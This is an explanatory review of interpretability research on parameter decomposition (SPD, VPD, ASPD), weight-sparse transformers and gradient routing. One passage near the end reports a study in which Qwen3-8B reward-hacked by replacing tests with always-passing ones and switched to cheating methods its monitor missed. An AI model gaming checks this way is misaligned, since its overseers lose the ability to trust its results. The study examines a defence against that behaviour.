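Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, list three faults that limited APD. Every component is as large as the whole network, so ten thousand components for a model with 67 million weights would take 670 billion numbers. APD also found the right answer only within a narrow range of settings, especially for the number of components to keep, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. Finally, APD relies on gradients, which are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

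Their replacement, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. A subcomponent of a 768 × 3,072 matrix needs only 3,840 numbers, 768 for one direction and 3,072 for the other. A matrix may have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for computations in superposition. SPD trains small networks to estimate each subcomponent's causal importance on each input, instead of using gradients and a fixed number of parts. It then ablates the subcomponents estimated to be unimportant by random amounts and checks whether the output stays the same.

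On the toy models of superposition, SPD's pieces pointed in almost exactly the right directions and were within about 3% of the right size, while APD's were about 10% too small. The researchers also inserted a matrix that passes two numbers through unchanged. A transcoder could keep dividing such a layer into narrower and narrower features. SPD used two subcomponents for it, the minimum for a matrix of rank two, and left the spare ones close to zero. APD failed on this network.

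Even for a tiny network, the right way to split the weights can be hard to know. Another toy model, with 50 neurons, learns to compute 100 simple functions. APD split its output matrix into about 100 parts, one per function, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that are nearly always active together, in effect one large block. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that APD was wrong because the number of components to keep was set badly. They also say they were unsure beforehand which answer was true, so this case is weaker evidence for SPD than the superposition toys, where the right parts are clear from the design.

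#### A first step to language models

SPD's importance estimators used one token at a time, which is too little for a transformer. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". The second "bank" probably matters more for what follows "manager", but an estimator that gets the same signal from both occurrences must score them alike. They added a small attention network so that the estimators could also use the other tokens and their positions.

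They tested this version on a two-layer toy transformer that has to repeat the token that followed a special marker's first appearance when the marker appears again. In the first layer, the token after the marker picks up the information that it follows the marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to that token and copies it. The decomposition recovered both steps. Five of the six query, key and value matrices had one subcomponent each, and the last value matrix, which has to carry the identity of one token out of 128, had 11.

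The decomposition's output matched the original model's almost perfectly, but its attention pattern matched much less closely in the first layer (a divergence of 0.385) than in the second (0.002). Some of this mismatch may be harmless, because most positions are irrelevant to the task. Even so, a decomposition can get the answer right while part of its internal computation differs from the original.

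Christensen and Smith then applied the method to GPT-2 small, using just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active subcomponents. A few of these, in the first feedforward layer, responded to the athletes' names. Suppressing the directions of those that responded to one athlete's name made the right sport much less likely in his sentence and had little effect on the other sentence.

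With so little data, most of the model is unused, and training can write a new, smaller circuit into the unused pieces instead of finding the one the model uses. To discourage this, the researchers replaced only a random selection of matrices at a time, so that no piece could depend on the others being present. An attention head whose query and key matrices have no active subcomponents still spreads its attention evenly over the text. The model may need this even attention, but the count of 96 does not include it.

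### Why the unneeded parts must be removable in any combination

Suppose two subcomponents affect the score of one candidate word. On a certain input, one adds 3 and the other subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts at once would let us call both unimportant, even though removing only one shifts the score by 3.

Bushnaq and colleagues count both as important in such a case. Counting only one would be wrong, because ablating the other would still change the score. An account that left out both would predict this output correctly, but it would mislead a developer who deleted one of them thinking it did nothing.

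The demand also excludes a decomposition that merely memorizes its training data. The earlier example of a transcoder that memorized sums showed this problem in a substitute network, but it can arise with pieces that add up to the original weights too. Take a network with a single weight, 2, which doubles its input, and a training set that contains only the inputs 1 and 5. We make up one part for each input, both equal to 2, and a leftover part of −2:

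2 + 2 − 2 = 2

We declare that only the first part is needed on the input 1, and only the second on the input 5. The outputs, 2 and 10, are correct, and the parts add up to the original weight. But the network has no separate mechanisms for 1 and 5, and the scheme has no part for the input 3.

We can detect this trick by testing partial combinations of the parts. If we leave the second part switched on for the input 1, the weight becomes 4 and the output is 4 instead of 2. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the general case, in which someone makes up a component for each training text, chosen to reproduce the model's output on that text. This requires no knowledge of the model's internals, and the result amounts to a giant lookup table.

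If a decomposition passes the test, explanations of single inputs can be combined. When one set of parts explains the output on one text and another set explains the output on a second text, a network with both sets switched on should still give nearly the right output on both. Researchers could then start with small cases, such as closing brackets or choosing pronouns, and build towards an account of the whole model.

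#### Random and worst-case ablations

Nobody can try every combination, so SPD tries random ones. In the example with +3 and −3, keeping a random fraction of each part shifts the score by 1 on average, which is enough to affect training. Random trials do worse when the errors are small and numerous. Suppose 50 unneeded parts each add 0.1 to a score and 50 others each subtract 0.1. When a random fraction of each is kept, their effects mostly cancel out, and the score typically shifts by about 0.3. Removing only the parts that subtract would shift it by 5.

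VPD therefore adds adversarial ablation, in which an optimiser searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal damages the output most. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when a language model was decomposed without this step, the same kind of search could make its predictions worse than random guessing by removing only parts marked as unneeded.

### How VPD learns the pieces

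VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents and a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Each v is a read direction, each u is a write direction, and C is the number of subcomponents, which the researcher sets. The remainder Δ is whatever the subcomponents don't cover, so the sum is exact by definition. The method always treats Δ as unneeded.

A separate network, the causal importance function, looks at the model's activations on a text. For every token and every subcomponent, it produces a number g between 0 and 1. A value of 0 is a prediction that the subcomponent can be ablated by any amount at that token, and a value of 1 is a prediction that it can't be ablated at all. The program then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

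m = g + (1 − g) × r

The number r is between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is, so the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, the mask equals r and can take any value from 0 to 1. If g is 0.2 and r is 0.5, the mask is 0.6. The program adds the masked subcomponents and the masked remainder to get a new matrix W′ for each token, then runs the model with W′ in place of W.

Training adjusts the subcomponents and the causal importance function together to make a weighted sum of five loss terms as small as possible:

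L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_stochastic + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder

In the table, f(x, W) is the model's output on the text x, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. D measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are identical.

| Loss term | What it measures | Weight β | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_adversarial | D between f(x, W) and f(x, W′), with r chosen to make D as large as possible | 0.5 | Unneeded parts can go in any combination |
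| L_stochastic | D between f(x, W) and f(x, W′), with r drawn at random | 0.5 | Unneeded parts can go in any combination |
| L_importance | The sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, averaged over tokens | 0.0002 | Few parts per input |
| L_frequency | The sum of gᵖ × log₂(1 + s), averaged over tokens, where s is the subcomponent's total gᵖ over the batch of texts | 0.0001 | Simple parts |
| L_remainder | The average squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 | Parts add up to the weights |

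The loss terms favor opposite values of g. Setting every g to 1 would make the masks harmless but L_importance very large. L_importance would be zero if every g were 0, but ablations would then ruin the output. Training should produce high values only for the subcomponents that the output depends on.

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, a g of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the sum, which makes the early stages easier. At p = 0.4, the same g adds about 0.4, so by the end even a small importance adds a lot to the sum, and training pushes many values to zero.

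L_frequency is needed because a subcomponent can be simple, even rank-one, and still serve two unrelated purposes. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed subcomponents that seemed to do one job when the incoming signal pointed along the read direction and another when it pointed the opposite way, much like the two poles of a neuron. Suppose such a subcomponent is important on eight tokens in a batch, four for each job. Splitting it in two would not reduce L_importance, because one subcomponent would still be important on each of the eight tokens. But the sum in L_frequency would fall from 8 × log₂ 9, about 25.4, to 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, about 18.6. The researchers chose the formula partly by trial and error and do not claim it is the best one.

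The adversarial search uses gradient ascent, repeatedly nudging the values of r in the direction that makes the output worse. Restarting the search on every batch would be slow, so during training it keeps its values of r from one batch to the next and updates them three times per training step. For the final evaluation, the researchers start new searches and run them for many more steps.

#### A second, larger network

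A causal importance is thus a prediction by a second neural network. In this study, that network was an eight-layer transformer whose dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model being studied. Its training used about 13 billion tokens of text, compared with about 52 billion for the language model. At six operations per weight per token, the usual rule of thumb, training the importance network alone took roughly twice as much computation as training the language model.

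The subcomponents are fixed matrices that anyone can inspect, so people can use the decomposition without understanding the importance network. But the claim that a given answer used certain subcomponents depends on that network's predictions. Ablation can test these predictions, so the results under adversarial ablation are especially important.

### Results on a model with 67 million weights

Bushnaq and colleagues trained the small four-layer language model described earlier and decomposed its 24 attention and feedforward matrices. They left out the matrix that converts tokens to vectors and back, which holds more than half of the weights, so the decomposition covers about 28 million of the model's 67 million weights. They also ran the tests of their method reported here.

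The decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were alive, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. At each position in a text, 205 had a causal importance above zero, about 2% of those alive. This count varies by layer, from 19 in the second layer to 92 in the fourth.

Some matrices shrank drastically. In the second layer, the query matrix has 768 rows and 768 columns, but only 15 living subcomponents. Fifteen rank-one pieces can't add up to a full matrix of that size, so unless the original had an unusually low rank, much of it must lie in pieces that the decomposition treats as practically never needed. (Most of the attention subcomponents also spread over several heads, which fits the earlier evidence that heads are not always natural units.)

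The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different subsets of the subcomponents. The last column gives the pretraining compute recovered, which is the point in training when the original model predicted equally well.

| What stays switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
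| The important subcomponents fully, the others by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Running only the 205 important subcomponents raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94. This lowers the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct next token only from about 6.7% to 5.3%. But the original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about an eighth of its training, so the increase is as large as the improvement in loss over the other seven eighths.

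The loss hardly moves near the end of training, so even a small increase in loss has a large effect on this measure. Leaving out the tiny remainder raises the loss by only 0.01, but that corresponds to almost a fifth of the compute. Bushnaq and colleagues compare VPD with a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4, for which the published figure is 10%. VPD replaces nearly all the layers' weights and recovers 8 to 27%, depending on the masks. The comparison favours VPD, but GPT-4 is a far larger model, and the measure relies on both models having used their training compute about equally well.

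The researchers could have made the fourth row's score much better by training directly for it. They chose not to because a lookup table can also get a good score with only the important subcomponents switched on.

### The comparison with transcoders

The team also trained ordinary and cross-layer transcoders for the same model. They replaced all four feedforward layers at once and recorded how much the loss rose for a given number of active parts. Because a transcoder feature and a subcomponent are different kinds of object, the team counted in three ways: active parts per matrix or layer, active parts per rebuilt feedforward output, and the total number of weights in the active parts. VPD did better than the transcoders by all three counts.

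In this comparison, VPD was trained to preserve the model's final output, which is also what the test measures, while the transcoders were trained to imitate individual layers. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared. The best of these transcoders raised the loss by 0.18 with 32 active features per layer and by about 0.23 with 16, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

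However, the transcoders did well only under the conditions in which they had learned. Some had received the original model's signals at every layer, and others had received signals that already contained the errors of earlier substitutes. Exchanging these conditions made the results much worse:

| Method | Rise in loss with original signals | Rise in loss with accumulated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original signals | From 0.18 | About 2.9 to 3.5 |
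| Transcoders trained on accumulated errors | About 1.6 to 2.2 | From 0.32 |
| VPD | About 0.32 to 0.42 | About 0.32 to 0.42 |

A substitute that computed the same thing as the original layer would do about equally well in both columns. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors, and they think VPD has higher loss in the matched cases because it does not do this.

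That is a plausible reading, but VPD's training also resembled this test, because its random masks create many mixtures of intact and damaged layers. The transcoders were also trained on 500 million tokens, about a twenty-sixth of VPD's total. A fairer comparison would train both methods on the same amount of text and with the same variety of damage.

### More capacity without more parts

Because of feature splitting, the parts of a transcoder depend on how many features the researcher allows. VPD's requirement about combinations should prevent such splitting. If training split one mechanism into many specialised copies and marked only one copy as needed on each input, the masks would switch some of the others back on. The combined output would then be too large and point in the wrong direction.

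Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number that became active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (The figure of 9,972 comes from a different criterion.) Sparsity and accuracy also hardly changed. In transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 features, the number of active features rose almost in proportion to the number available.

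They also matched parts between small and large versions, counting two parts as a match if the cosine similarity of their write directions was above 0.5. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the small transcoder, 57% of the features had more than one match in the large one, which suggests that features split in the larger version, compared with 2.7% of the parts for VPD.

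The second test is less convincing than the first because subcomponents that fail to reappear also score low on a test for splitting. The steady count in the first test does not have this problem. When the researchers repeated VPD with a different random starting point, the average similarity of a write direction to its closest counterpart was only 0.48, below the threshold for a match, so many subcomponents probably had no match, let alone two.

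### Different runs find different pieces

If a network had one correct division into parts, repeated runs should converge on it. The team trained VPD from five random starting points. For each part in one run, they found the most similar part in another run, and then they averaged these similarities:

| What they compared | Average similarity between runs | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| VPD write directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
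| VPD read directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD whole rank-one pieces | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Transcoders trained on layer outputs | 0.81 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on layer outputs | 0.61 | – |
| Transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 | – |

The figure of 0.28 is low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. If both directions have a similarity of 0.5, the matrices score only 0.25. The first two rows give a fairer comparison with transcoders. In those rows, VPD is slightly more consistent than transcoders that also learned from the final output, and much less consistent than transcoders trained in the usual way.

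Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these numbers matter, and suggest that a network may have many equally good divisions. The toy matrix with four weights also had several divisions, but there the choice depended on the inputs, whereas here only the random starting point differed. A developer who runs VPD twice can therefore expect the two lists of responsible pieces to overlap only loosely. Both lists might still support the same explanation in words, but similarity scores can't show whether they do.

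### What a longer adversarial search finds

The most serious weakness concerns the demand that VPD was designed to meet. The team gave the adversarial search more and more steps to find a harmful combination among the supposedly unneeded parts:

| Steps of search | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For scale, giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,277. After 160 steps, the model's divergence is far higher because it gives high probability to wrong tokens. After 20 steps, the model's text is damaged but not complete nonsense. These ablations affect only what the causal importance function had marked as at least partly removable.

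Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits each add a little noise, and these contributions normally cancel out. A search can break a decomposition that most people would consider correct by keeping all the noise of one sign and removing the rest, as in the example with a hundred small contributions. They suggest that in practice a decomposition needs to survive only the ablations someone would realistically perform, such as removing a model's knowledge of biology.

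The noise argument probably doesn't explain the whole failure. The evaluation used the same ablation pattern for all 128 texts in a batch, so that the search couldn't exploit quirks of a single text. If one pattern ruins the predictions on all 128, the cause looks more like a systematic defect than noise. The researchers think much better robustness is achievable with a better search during training and a better importance function. They also say it remains unclear whether the current decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations of single texts into larger ones.

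A causal importance near zero is therefore evidence that the subcomponent can be safely removed along with most ordinary selections of other unneeded parts, though not necessarily with every selection.

### A test on larger models

VPD's developers say the next step is to apply it to larger models. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues, who had no part in developing VPD, tested it on one weight matrix in each of three pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B. They compared it with their own method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), and allowed an average of 32 active subcomponents per token.

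One measure was an intruder test. A language model is given four examples on which a subcomponent is active and one on which a different subcomponent is active, and has to pick the odd one out. On Gemma-2-2B, VPD scored 0.20, the same as guessing, and ASPD scored 0.62. VPD's subcomponents also tended to be active on the same tokens as one another, with an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD. In the original study's small model, however, VPD's subcomponents had done about as well on an intruder test as ordinary transcoder features, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

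A score at chance level suggests that training failed to find a sensible division. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the learning signal. VPD evaluates a piece of an early matrix by its effect on the model's final output, and in a deep model that signal has to pass back through many layers. Adding a term that compares the matrix's own output before and after decomposition improved VPD, but it still performed worse than ASPD.

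This result may not be conclusive, since the test came from the developers of a rival method and used 2 billion tokens, compared with 13 billion in the original study. VPD also needs a good deal of tuning for each new model. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the weight of the importance term and two learning rates usually take the most work to tune. But if a method works only after long tuning, that is itself an obstacle to using it on large models.

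ASPD gets its local signal by training a sparse autoencoder and a set of rank-one pieces together. Each autoencoder feature controls one piece, which is on only when the feature is active. The active pieces have to reproduce the output of the weight matrix. This method links every piece to a feature that a person may be able to recognise, and it does not require running the rest of the model during training.

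ASPD drops two of VPD's requirements. Cao and colleagues tried VPD's training terms for adding up to the original weights and for surviving independent ablations, but left them out because their effects were mixed or negative. Their framework includes the transcoder as a special case. ASPD's training therefore does nothing to rule out a lookup table, the error that VPD's masks penalise directly. ASPD scales to a model with eight billion weights, but there is less reason to regard its pieces as parts of that model's own weights.

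## Training a model so that its weights are easier to assign

A developer who controls training can try to make a model's weights easier for people to divide into parts. All the methods in the previous section start with a finished model, which was trained without that goal. OpenAI has trained transformers in which nearly every weight is zero, which leaves few connections to trace. Another method, gradient routing, limits which weights can learn from which data, so the developer knows in advance where the model will store what it learns about a given subject.

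### Keeping most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they keep only the weights largest in magnitude in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They start with dense matrices and gradually lower the share of weights they keep, usually over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it one of the largest in magnitude in its matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero at the end of training.

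A neuron in such a model can read from only a few channels, which are the individual numbers in the residual stream. It can't easily use a concept spread over hundreds of channels, so training tends to keep each concept in a few channels.

The zeros also weaken the objection that individual weights depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Rotating the axes of a sparse model would fill in its zeros, so requiring sparsity favors some axes over others. For example, the matrix [[2, 0], [0, 0]] has one nonzero weight, but turning its axes by 45 degrees gives [[1, 1], [1, 1]], which has four.

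### Circuits in sparse and dense models

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks to test whether sparsity makes circuits smaller. In each, the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

The researchers build their circuits from small parts called nodes. A node is either a neuron, one number in an attention head's query, key or value, or one channel at the point where a layer reads or writes it. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

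To find the circuit for a task, the researchers train an on/off switch for every node and leave the model's weights unchanged. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training data. The training penalises both wrong answers and the number of nodes left on. They then adjust the number of nodes until the circuit reaches a fixed loss on the task. Their usual target is 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

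At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well overall. Ablating only a task's circuit severely damaged the sparse model's performance on that task.

Some of the 16-fold difference may come from how edges are counted, because the method removes nodes rather than individual edges. If ten channels and ten neurons remain in a dense model, all 100 weights between them count as edges, even if most of them hardly matter. A sparse model has few weights between them. Gao and colleagues say it would be better to prune the edges directly.

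Setting more of a model's weights to zero while keeping its total size fixed made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. A wider model has more possible places for the same number of connections, and fewer connections per neuron. The models in this comparison had between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights. Nobody has yet found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

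### A circuit with twelve nodes

The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe in full. In this task, the string begins with one of two tokens, an opening bracket followed by either a double or a single quotation mark. Gao and colleagues found the following steps:

| Step | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| The first feedforward layer reads channels 205 and 207 of the residual stream | 2 | – |
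| Two neurons, 863 and 2790, each take input from one of these channels; one detects the double quotation mark and the other the single one | 2 | 2 |
| Both neurons write to channel 985, which is positive for either mark, and to channel 460, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one | 2 | 4 |
| The attention layer in layer 10 reads channels 985 and 460 | 2 | – |
| Head 82 turns channel 985 into a key and channel 460 into a value, and compares the key with a nearly constant query | 3 | 2 |
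| The head writes the result to channel 83, which determines the closing mark | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 9 |

Suppose for simplicity that an active neuron adds or subtracts 1. An opening double mark then puts +1 in both channel 985 and channel 460, while an opening single mark puts +1 in channel 985 and −1 in channel 460. At the end of the string, the head attends to the earlier token with a high key, which is the opening mark. It copies that token's value, +1 or −1, and the sign determines which mark the model predicts.

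To test the claim that the query is nearly constant, the researchers replaced it with a constant, which raised the loss on all the training data by 0.000026. Setting the query to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, so the constant accounts for most, but not all, of the query's effect on the loss.

The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges, and this circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 could matter for other pieces of code. When the researchers checked the nodes on all the training data, only some kept exactly the same meaning. "Quote detector" is a good name for channel 985 on this task but may be incomplete elsewhere.

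This example is also tidier than most. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks that looked simple and spent about a day on each circuit, including time removing leftover nodes by hand. Across all 20 tasks, the automatically pruned circuits had hundreds or thousands of edges on average.

#### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. An average is a poor way to count brackets because it falls as the number of tokens grows. Two open brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among ten.

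The researchers therefore expected the model to treat long nested lists as flat, and it did. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an extra open bracket in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability made the same error on long lists, which is some evidence that they count brackets in a similar way.

The published diagram of this circuit has seven nodes and four edges, but its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Parts that the researchers left out of their description, mostly because they seemed redundant, have another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

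### Describing single weights

A circuit shows what a weight does on one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether one short description could cover everything a weight is used for. They set feedforward weights to zero one at a time and recorded which predictions changed. They then gave the most affected passages to a language model, which wrote candidate rules for when the weight matters. One weight mattered mainly around words for speech, such as "called" and "shouted".

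To test a rule, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies and calculate how much of the damage this avoids:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the rule − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

If the original loss is 2.000, removing the weight raises it to 2.010, and keeping the weight only where the rule applies gives 2.001, then recovery is 0.9. A rule passes if its recovery is at least 0.75 and keeping the weight only where the rule does *not* apply recovers at most 0.25. It also may not apply to more than half of all tokens. The strictest version of the test uses ten new samples of text:

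| Model | Share of weights that are nonzero | Share of nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | About 1% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | About 2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | Practically all | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | Practically all | 0.4% |

The two story models, which Drori released in 2026, make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Sparsity helps here mainly by leaving fewer weights to explain. Of every 1,000 weights in the sparse model, about 20 are nonzero and two of those have a reliable rule, which leaves 18 unexplained. In the dense model, about 15 have such a rule and 985 do not.

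Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights failed the test. A rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight contributes.

### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

Since developers are unlikely to replace their best models with sparse ones, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an existing dense model and added a "bridge" before every attention and feedforward layer to convert the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back.

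Training penalises inaccurate translations. It also runs computations that start in one model and finish in the other, and requires their predictions to nearly match those of the dense model alone. The researchers used only mixtures with a single switch between the models, though ideally they would have trained on every possible mixture of sparse and dense layers.

They tested the bridges on a dense model with four layers. In the connected sparse model, they found a channel that carries the type of quotation mark. They took the difference between its activations for a single and a double mark, translated it through the bridge, and added the result to the dense model's activations. The probability of a single closing mark rose steeply, even though the input string had begun with a double mark. In a second test, they shifted a signal for "return True" towards the one for "while True", which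 should be followed by a colon. The colon became more likely, but the effect was weaker.

These results suggest that the two models represent the type of quotation mark in corresponding ways in this case. The results do not identify which of the dense model's weights compute it, because the bridge translates activations rather than weights. Like a transcoder, a bridged sparse model is a substitute for the dense model and could produce the same outputs in a different way. Gao and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary.

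### Choosing where a model stores a subject

Gradient routing leaves the number of weights alone and controls what each of them can learn. Normally, the gradients from every training example can adjust every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply these gradients by a mask that depends on the example. In their code, an activation *a* passes through this step:

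x = m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

Here *m* is the mask, and stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but passes no gradient back. *x* equals *a* for any value of *m*, so the mask does not change the model's prediction. But the mask multiplies the gradient that flows back through *a* to earlier weights. If *m* is 0 for a text about viruses, that text can't change those weights through this activation.

In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 303 million weights and routed all gradients for predicting the token "California" to a single channel of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, adding a number to that channel made the model write about California. The channel was also closely aligned with the tokens for Sacramento, Oregon and Texas, although the researchers had not routed the gradients for those tokens to it.

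Once a region contains features that help with a subject, the model also uses them on related examples that nobody has labelled. This reduces the error on those examples, so other weights have less left to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. It makes the method practical when labels are incomplete, but it also means that a region's contents can be broader than its label. For example, a channel labelled "California" might also respond to Oregon.

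A region can also learn functions unrelated to its subject. In a model with 700 million weights, the researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Ablating these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general educational text, so they clearly had other functions too. After further training on general text and a brief retraining on two virology documents, the increases were 0.18 on virology and 0.03 on general text. The lasting damage was therefore mostly to virology.

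### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserve some attention heads and neurons for a subject and treat the training data in three ways:

| Text | Prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject | Uses the whole model | Only the reserved ones |
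| Labelled as something else | Reserved weights set to zero | All the others |
| Unlabelled | Uses the whole model | All |

They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. In every layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology, and after training they set the reserved weights to zero. For comparison, they trained models on data without the biology articles, and on data that also excluded medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences.

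At any level of performance on general topics, the model with masking was worse at biology than either of these. Masking presumably also removed some of the biology learned from articles with other labels, which a filter based on labels leaves in the training data. The final model was slightly worse on general topics than one trained normally, as if it had been trained with 5 or 6% less compute.

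#### Checking whether the subject leaked

Assigning a subject to a region is only useful if the other weights don't learn it as well. Cloud and colleagues checked this in a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16. Then they trained a separate decoder to rebuild all ten digits from the second half alone, without changing the encoding. The decoder rebuilt 5 to 9 well, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This shows that the second half held little information about those digits that a decoder of this kind could use.

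Shilov and colleagues put a number on leakage in a language model. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and routed the Spanish to a reserved region. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After ablating the region, they measured how well the model still predicted Spanish. Then they trained ordinary models on the English stories plus different amounts of Spanish, to find out how much Spanish gives the same performance. The answer was 965,000 tokens:

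leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

The remaining weights had thus learned less than 1% of what they could have learned from the unlabelled Spanish. Among models with 8 to 64 million weights, the larger ones leaked less. That is encouraging, but the range of sizes is small, and Spanish is much easier to tell apart from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology.

Good performance on this measure could also mean that the knowledge is still there but suppressed. To check this, the researchers retrained the Wikipedia model on a mixture of biology and other text and counted the steps until it predicted biology text as well as a normal model. It needed 350 steps, the same number as the model trained without articles on biology or related subjects. A model treated with RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after training, needed only 50.

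### Adding a region to a finished model

Routing can also be applied to a model that has already been pretrained. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) add two sets of new neurons to a trained model and freeze its original weights. They tested this on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by cheating. When a monitor detects cheating, they train only the first set of new neurons on that attempt. They train both sets on all other attempts, and delete the first set at the end.

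In the main experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B had to write code to solve arithmetic puzzles, and a test to check the answer. It could cheat in three ways, but the monitor could detect only one, which was to replace the test with one that always passes. When the researchers penalised detected cheating, the model switched to another method and cheated on about 26% of attempts. With routing, it cheated on up to 38% of attempts before they deleted the neurons and almost never afterwards. The share of puzzles it solved was also about 16 percentage points higher than before this training.

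In a control experiment, both sets of neurons learned from every attempt, and the model still cheated on about 22% of attempts after the deletion. Deleting neurons was therefore not enough by itself, and the routing had collected most of the cheating in one place. But this applies only to what the model learned during the new training, and the eight billion original weights are no easier to assign than before.

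### What the two approaches cost

| | Weight-sparse training | Gradient routing |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | 100 to 1,000 times that of an equally capable dense model, for both training and use | Equivalent to 5 or 6% of training compute in the Wikipedia test |
| Loss of capability | Increases as more weights become zero | Small on other subjects in the Wikipedia test, but large in the virology test before further training |
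| Scale reached | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | 700 million weights when trained from scratch, and eight billion or more with added neurons |
| What it locates | Individual connections in a circuit | A region that holds a subject or behaviour |

If training takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, a model that normally takes a day to train would take between three months and almost three years on the same hardware. Much of the slowdown comes from the design of current chips, which are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and gain little when most of the numbers are scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues expect improvements, but think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They suggest training sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, then looking in larger models for the circuits found in the sparse ones.

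This plan depends on sparse and dense models working in similar ways. The evidence so far is the bridge experiments, the mistake both kinds of model make with long lists, and the fact that both predict the same tokens poorly. The last is weak evidence, since two models can predict the same tokens poorly for different reasons.

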